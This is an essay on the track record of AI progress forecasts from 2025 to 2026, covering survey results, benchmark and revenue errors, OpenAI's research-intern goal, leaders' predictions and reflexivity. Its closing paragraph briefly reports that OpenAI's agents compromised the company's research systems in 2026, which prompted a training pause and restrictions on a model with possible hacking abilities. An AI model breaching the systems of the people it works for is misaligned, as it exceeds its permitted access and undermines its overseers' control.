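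About 70% of the forecasts scored better than one that treated every possible value as equally likely. The average score was still well below the site's usual standard, despite prize money. Forecasters were also overconfident when they expected too much. The outcome was then more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, outcomes would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

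### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast 2025. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI, the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project scored the forecasts together. The starting figures below include the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the survey was open.

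| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
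| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The group's FrontierMath forecast was off by less than a percentage point, partly because many members answered after o3's unexpectedly high score. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and o3 raised it to 24% before the end of 2024. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that 24% was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before o3's result. Those who answered later gave much higher figures.

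The forecasters expected Cybench scores to rise by 27 points, but the scores rose by 47. Judging by the few dozen written explanations, some forecasters focused on how hard the test was and didn't extend the trend in scores. Others thought companies would keep quiet about high scores because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. Many expected companies to tune their models for SWE-bench, but scores on that test rose by 9 points instead of the predicted 16.

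After the forecasts were scored, Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems and may not include the strongest models at the end of the year.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but the weapons forecast went wrong because many people doubted that a model could give beginners meaningful help.

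Revenue was almost twice the forecast. The survey gave forecasters an out-of-date starting figure; the companies' revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate. This matches the result of the 2022 forecasting tournament, where short-term accuracy did not help to choose between long-term views.

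### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared how well various groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders expected advances slightly too early. Todd suggests that when leaders said something would happen in six months, readers should have expected it in six to 18 months.

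Todd's evidence includes LEAP questions on mathematics, programming, time horizons and use at work, as well as revenue forecasts and a survey of AI researchers. For example, superforecasters expected the combined revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the rate reached $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, forecast a rate of $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

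The forecasts compared here are not a representative sample. Several of the measures also depend on the same improvement in language models, so together they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests. Including forecasts for 2030 further biases the comparison toward faster-than-expected progress, because AI can exceed them early but can't fall short of them until 2030.

Forecasters generally underestimated progress, but it is less certain which groups underestimated it most. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 2022 and in LEAP's first waves, but in spring 2026 they expected time horizons to grow slightly faster than the experts did. Leaders are even harder to compare with panels, because they choose what to predict and seldom say how sure they are, while panellists give probabilities for set questions.

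Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and so has an interest in showing that others were too cautious. But Todd also graded his own forecasts. Of five formal ones, three were within their stated ranges and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Todd had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, in a forecast made in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

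### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced OpenAI's goals of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The Information treated the dates as a very specific prediction by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

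On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but did not specify how often the system must succeed.

According to published figures, AI agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. Between January and July, the agents generally became more successful at tasks of several lengths. Researchers also asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

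eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Tasks of a few days are longer still. Agents also did very little high-level planning.

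A human intern needs supervision too, so the interventions don't disqualify the system. OpenAI arguably met its goal, but under a lenient definition and with itself as judge, which Fortune (2026) also noted. The test would have been stronger if OpenAI had set a success rate in 2025 and let outsiders choose the tasks. The 2028 goal will be even harder to judge without similar rules, because a "true" researcher has to decide what is worth studying.

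### Forecasts that were too fast

Other public claims did worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had verdicts by September 2026. Of those five, only the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The table shows the four that failed.

| Who | Prediction | Due |
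|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021 |
| Dario Amodei | AI will write 90% of code | 2025 |
| Elon Musk | AI will be smarter than any human | End of 2025 |
| Sam Altman | AI agents will join the workforce | 2025 |

The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its success rate of one in five is not a fair estimate of how often leaders are right. It also uses language models to check its verdicts. Its list gives the impression that AI was overhyped and Todd gives the opposite impression, largely because they chose different forecasts to grade.

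The verdicts also depend on what the grader measures. Hinton's 2016 prediction was about accuracy, though he added that people should stop training radiologists. The site judged it by employment, and the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase doesn't show whether software could read scans better than radiologists could. Altman's prediction counts as a miss, but *AI 2027* made a similar one, that coding agents would begin to work more like employees, and the AI Futures Project judged it mostly correct.

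Amodei's claim is a good test of Todd's rule. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as expecting AI to write 90% of code in "3 to 6 months" and judges this false as of September 2025. By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies, roughly a year after his deadline. That delay is close to Todd's upper limit, but the share may still be below 90%, and Amodei hadn't limited his claim to leading companies.

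Sceptics also got some forecasts right. Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four tasks from a list used in a bet about AI, and the same review marks this correct. Robots that fold laundry are behind the 2016 survey's forecast, and the public worries about AI less than forecasters expected.

### Why short forecasts sometimes fail

Forecasts are clearly less accurate when they look decades ahead. RAND's 1964 panel and the 2016 survey of AI researchers each missed at least one milestone by about 25 years or more. Over shorter periods, the effect is less clear. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were less accurate than those under a year. LEAP's experts forecast AI performance on a programming benchmark for 2026, and AI surpassed their forecast almost immediately.

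The one-year forecast for FrontierMath was more accurate than the forecast for 2030, but this may be because different people made them. The 421 people in the AI Digest survey were nearly right about 2025, while AI was years early in passing the LEAP experts' median forecast for 2030. The survey had attracted an unusual number of people who expected rapid progress, and the experts might have been too low for 2025 as well. The same people would have to answer both questions to show whether forecasting further ahead made the difference.

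Extending a trend usually improves a forecast, if the forecaster chooses the right trend. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that extended trends beat the participants' median. Forecasts that ignored the trend on Cybench were too low, but forecasts that extended the revenue trend were also too low, because growth sped up. Todd chose figures halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable in early 2025 but turned out to be wrong.

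Extrapolating a trend also works only if steady work is enough to reach the goal. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala distinguished insight, which nobody can schedule, from "grind", which managers can schedule fairly well. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when they will solve major problems. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original ideas, but AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Forecasters had extrapolated the trend in test results, but many assumed that original mathematics would need something more, which led to the largest forecasting error of 2026.

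### Errors that forecasters share

LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public all made forecasts that were too low for both mathematics and programming. If their errors had been independent, some groups' forecasts would have been too high. All three groups had seen the same slow progress on benchmarks and knew the same history of failed promises about AI.

Forecasts have not always erred in the same direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an early check of the 2016 survey of AI researchers, found about as many milestones ahead of the forecasts as behind them and judged the researchers' overall view of progress "just right". Prieto also found no overall bias in 2023. The general underestimate therefore dates from the last few years, when progress sped up. A forecaster who now moves every date earlier by a fixed amount assumes that people will keep underestimating AI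 progress by as much as before.

Sarma and colleagues consider the shift towards earlier AGI dates a robust signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power. They call these approaches independent, but also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can give them the same errors. These ties weaken the signal, because forecasters who know one another may change their dates in response to each other as well as to new evidence. Lifland of the AI Futures Project, for instance, moved a forecast earlier partly because of time spent with people who expected AGI sooner.

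### Ability, use and effect

A popular explanation is that AI's abilities grow as fast as optimists expect but its usefulness lags behind. Epoch AI thinks its survey largely supports this, with revenue as an exception. Use at work is another exception, since it was also higher than most LEAP panellists expected.

AI has been slow to affect the whole economy, as most forecasters expected. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found minimal effects on the Danish labour market through early 2024. They also describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had worked 20% faster. A company can therefore pay for a tool that its staff like before it makes them more productive. Later tools are much better, but the trial is a reason not to use AI revenue as a measure of AI's effect on output.

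Someone who followed the benchmarks in 2025 would have been right to prepare for stronger hacking tools but wrong to expect mass unemployment within a year.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can affect what it predicts, which is called *reflexivity*. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic AI forecasts attract money and talented staff and may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Their main example is Moore's Law, which the chip industry turned into a shared plan. They don't estimate how large the effect is for AGI. Forecasts that AGI would arrive soon have plausibly helped companies raise money, but investors were also responding to products that people were buying.

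Reflexivity is clearest when the forecaster controls the result. OpenAI chose its date for the research intern, decided how many people and chips to devote to the work, and judged whether it had succeeded, while a superforecaster has none of these powers. The leaders' relatively good record in Todd's comparison may therefore reflect their control over their companies as much as their foresight. They also know about unreleased models, and they have a motive to name early dates, which impress investors and recruits.

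Warnings can also cause companies to slow down. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for about two weeks after its agents compromised its research systems. On 7 August, it imposed further restrictions, under a framework it had written in advance, because of early evidence that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. The restrictions could have delayed Astra, but they barely reduced the amount of AI research that week. A rule covering every model would have prevented the company from shifting the work to other models.
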